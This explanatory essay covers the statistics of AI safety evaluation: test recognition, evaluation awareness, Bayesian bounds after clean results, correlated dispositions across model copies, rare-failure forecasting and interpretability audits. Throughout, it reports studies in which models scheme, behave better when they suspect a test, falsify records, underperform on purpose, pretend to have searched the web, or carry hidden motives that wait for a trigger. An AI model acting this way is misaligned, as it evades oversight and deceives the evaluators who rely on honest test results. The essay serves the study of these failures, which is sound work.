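In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test informed by the Hugging Face break-in, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. The drop is too large to be luck unless there were only a handful of runs, but how low a failure rate the 0% supports depends on the number of runs. Zero failures in 50 runs is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%, and zero in 5,000 runs with a rate of 0.06%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

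### How often do models recognise tests?

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 full records of tests and of real ChatGPT conversations, and asked it which were which. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of test as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. At these rates, it would fail to recognize at most 110 of 10,000 conventional tests, and only those would count.

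But a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text. The tool found signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of runs of one safety test and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. If those figures are right, at least 7,400 of 10,000 trials would count because the model didn't suspect a test, and the limit would be about 0.04%, not 3%.

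The higher recognition rate is probably safer to use, because a misaligned model trying to avoid detection has a reason to consider whether it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, also treat direct questioning as an upper bound, although they note that nobody has checked whether models answer such questions honestly.

Li and colleagues compared 12 models on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did best in its family. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on records of models working as agents. These scores do not translate directly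 into the share of tests a model recognises, and they depend on the material. For example, every model that Li and colleagues used as a judge rated conversations written by Claude as more realistic than others. But it is fairly clear that newer models are better at telling tests from real use, and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this ability also grows with a model's size.

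### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it would otherwise. Researchers can check whether recognition affects behaviour by interfering with it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention being in a test, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being in a test reduced it.

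Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) show in *The Evaluation Differential* how a model's awareness of being tested can undermine a safety claim. Suppose a model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer wants the rate in real use to stay below 10%. If awareness of the tests suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%. They also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a gap. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average over both as one that misbehaves half the time in each.

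A test can also overstate the risk if the model misbehaves because it thinks it is in a simulation where nothing matters.

Training against misbehaviour can make test results harder to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo's training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, which may explain some of the improvement. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced where such awareness came from in its o3 model. During training meant only to improve the model's abilities, the share of alignment tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. "Metagaming" is OpenAI's broader term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

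Later safety training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and visible metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the graders. In another test, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%.

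Some evaluators have stopped relying on such tests. Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime because the model so often said it was being tested (quoted in Willison 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

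### Tests made from real work

Williams and colleagues tried to solve the problem by making the tests look like real use. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write that reply. GPT-5.2 classified at most about 14% of these as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If the same held for a misaligned model, at least 8,600 of 10,000 trials would count, and the limit would be about 0.035%.

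This is a great improvement, but ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do serious harm. If one in 1,000 does, 10,000 clean conversations contain only ten such chances, and the limit on how often the model takes them is again 26%. Conventional safety tests offer many more chances but are easy to recognise as tests. For the worst risks, it may be impossible to avoid this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models, so a model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test.

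Coding agents have more opportunities to do harm, but their work is harder to simulate because they run commands and change files. OpenAI had another model imitate the results of those commands. At first, a judge model misidentified the simulated work as real 11.6% of the time. When the imitator also had a copy of the original code, past results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

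### What a pass does to a belief

The upper limit describes how surprising a clean result would be, not how likely the model is to be misaligned. For that, an analyst needs a starting probability. Suppose it is 5%, that an aligned model always passes the tests, and that a misaligned one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the model is misaligned is

0.05*q* ÷ (0.05*q* + 0.95)

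If *q* is 0.9, the chance falls only from 5% to 4.5%. If *q* is 0.1, it falls to 0.5%. The number of trials affects the chance only through *q*. Running ten times as many trials may change *q* a lot if the model misbehaves at random, but hardly at all if it recognises the tests.

For example, suppose *q* is 0.9 because a misaligned model has a 90% chance of passing each test by luck. If the results are independent, ten passes lower the chance of misalignment to 1.8%. But if *q* is 0.9 because nine in ten misaligned models can recognise this kind of test, those models will pass every time, and the chance of misalignment never falls below 4.5%.

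The starting figure matters as much as the tests. After the weaker test, an analyst who began at 1% would end at 0.9%, while one who began at 5% would end at 4.5%. The difference comes from judgements the analysts made before any testing, and the 2006 bioterrorism assessment similarly relied on experts' judgements about terrorists.

### A million copies of one model

If a company runs a million copies of a model for a year and sees no sabotage, 3/*n* seems to give a limit of three in a million. But the copies share the same weights, so if training has produced a model that waits for a particular sign before acting, all the copies are waiting for that sign. If it is a news report that the company plans to replace the model, many copies could act in the same week after a year without any observed sabotage.

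To estimate how often training produces such a model, the company has only one trial per model, however many copies it runs. If it has trained ten models and none has turned out to be misaligned, the upper limit is 26%. The ten trials are also not independent if the company trained the models in similar ways.

Tests can have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's test suite for Haiku 4.5 consisted of many similar variants of three scenarios, so even thousands of runs would have covered only three situations. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that evaluators calculate uncertainty by task and by context instead of treating every run as independent.

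Suppose a company wants the chance of a disaster to be no more than one in 10,000 a year. It gives its model a million tasks a year, and its safeguards stop all but one in 1,000 attempts at harm. If the model attempts harm at random, it must do so in no more than one task in ten million to meet the company's target. To show this, the company would need 30 million trials without an attempt at harm, which is expensive but conceivable.

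If the danger is instead a disposition that all copies share, more trials of the same kind may not help. Suppose a misaligned model would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster within a year despite the safeguards. To meet the target, the company must reduce the chance that its model is misaligned to 0.1%. If that chance is 5% before testing, passing the tests lowers it to 0.1% only if they would catch about 98% of misaligned models. The company could not reach 0.1% by counting models either, because it would need about 3,000 independently trained ones with no failures. No one can check a rating in words, such as Anthropic's "low", against a target like this.

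### Forecasting failures rarer than the sample

For failures that do occur at random, researchers have found ways to learn more from a small sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a model would fail on each question, even when that probability was tiny, rather than only recording whether it failed. The highest probability in a set of questions grows in a regular way as the set gets larger, so they fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it to estimate the highest probability in a larger set.

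They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000 questions, and came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, they came that close in 72% of cases, and they underestimated the danger about a third of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05 in the highest probability. The method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the questions in real use, an assumption that fails if the model recognises tests.

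Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a different method, altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common and then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers in 250 of 500 samples, and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give each of those answers. The original's estimated rate is then (250 ÷ 500) ÷ 5,000, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the original model, there would probably have been no harmful answers.

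They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes complies with. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74%.

Researchers can check these methods only where they can also count failures directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which describes another such method, therefore limits its accuracy claims to probabilities that direct sampling could reach.

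Williams and colleagues ran the most realistic check by comparing forecasts for OpenAI's models with the models' behaviour after release. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one, but they were better for the behaviours that changed most. The worst forecast was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

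For unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, they calculated that a sample of about 700,000 replies would reliably reveal anything more common than 2.86 in 100,000. That threshold is nearly seven times 3/*n*, because they assumed that auditors would need to see ten examples to be sure of noticing a new pattern, and allowed for up to ten such patterns. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

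### Looking inside

Inspecting a model's reasoning and internal activity could help a developer catch a larger share of misaligned models without running more trials. The written reasoning is the easiest to read, but it is incomplete. Heidari and colleagues could use the internal activity of each of six open models to tell tests from ordinary prompts better than chance, but no more than 6.1% of the models' outputs showed any sign that the model was aware of being tested. The prompts that looked most like tests from the internal activity were mostly not the ones on which the models mentioned being tested. Anthropic likewise reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized". The reasoning also has to be read carefully, since o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work.

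Anthropic's tool for turning a model's internal activity into text uses two copies of the model. One describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic trains the pair until the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic says the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes mention things that are not in the text the model was reading, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

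A description might also identify a piece of the model's internal activity without revealing anything about its content. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar tool, in which the descriptions were enough to pick the right piece of activity out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simpler statistical tools were better at classifying the same activity, so the descriptions left out some of the information in it.

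Anthropic also tested directly whether the tool helps auditors find hidden aims. It trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a secret motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked auditors to work out the motive. Without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

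If an inspection caught 15% of misaligned models and never flagged an aligned one, a clean result would lower a 5% chance of misalignment to 4.3%. Auditors in the experiment had to name the exact motive, which is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so they might detect more than 15% of misaligned models. But the motive showed up in dozens of visible habits, and a model trying to hide its aims would presumably have fewer and so be harder to catch.
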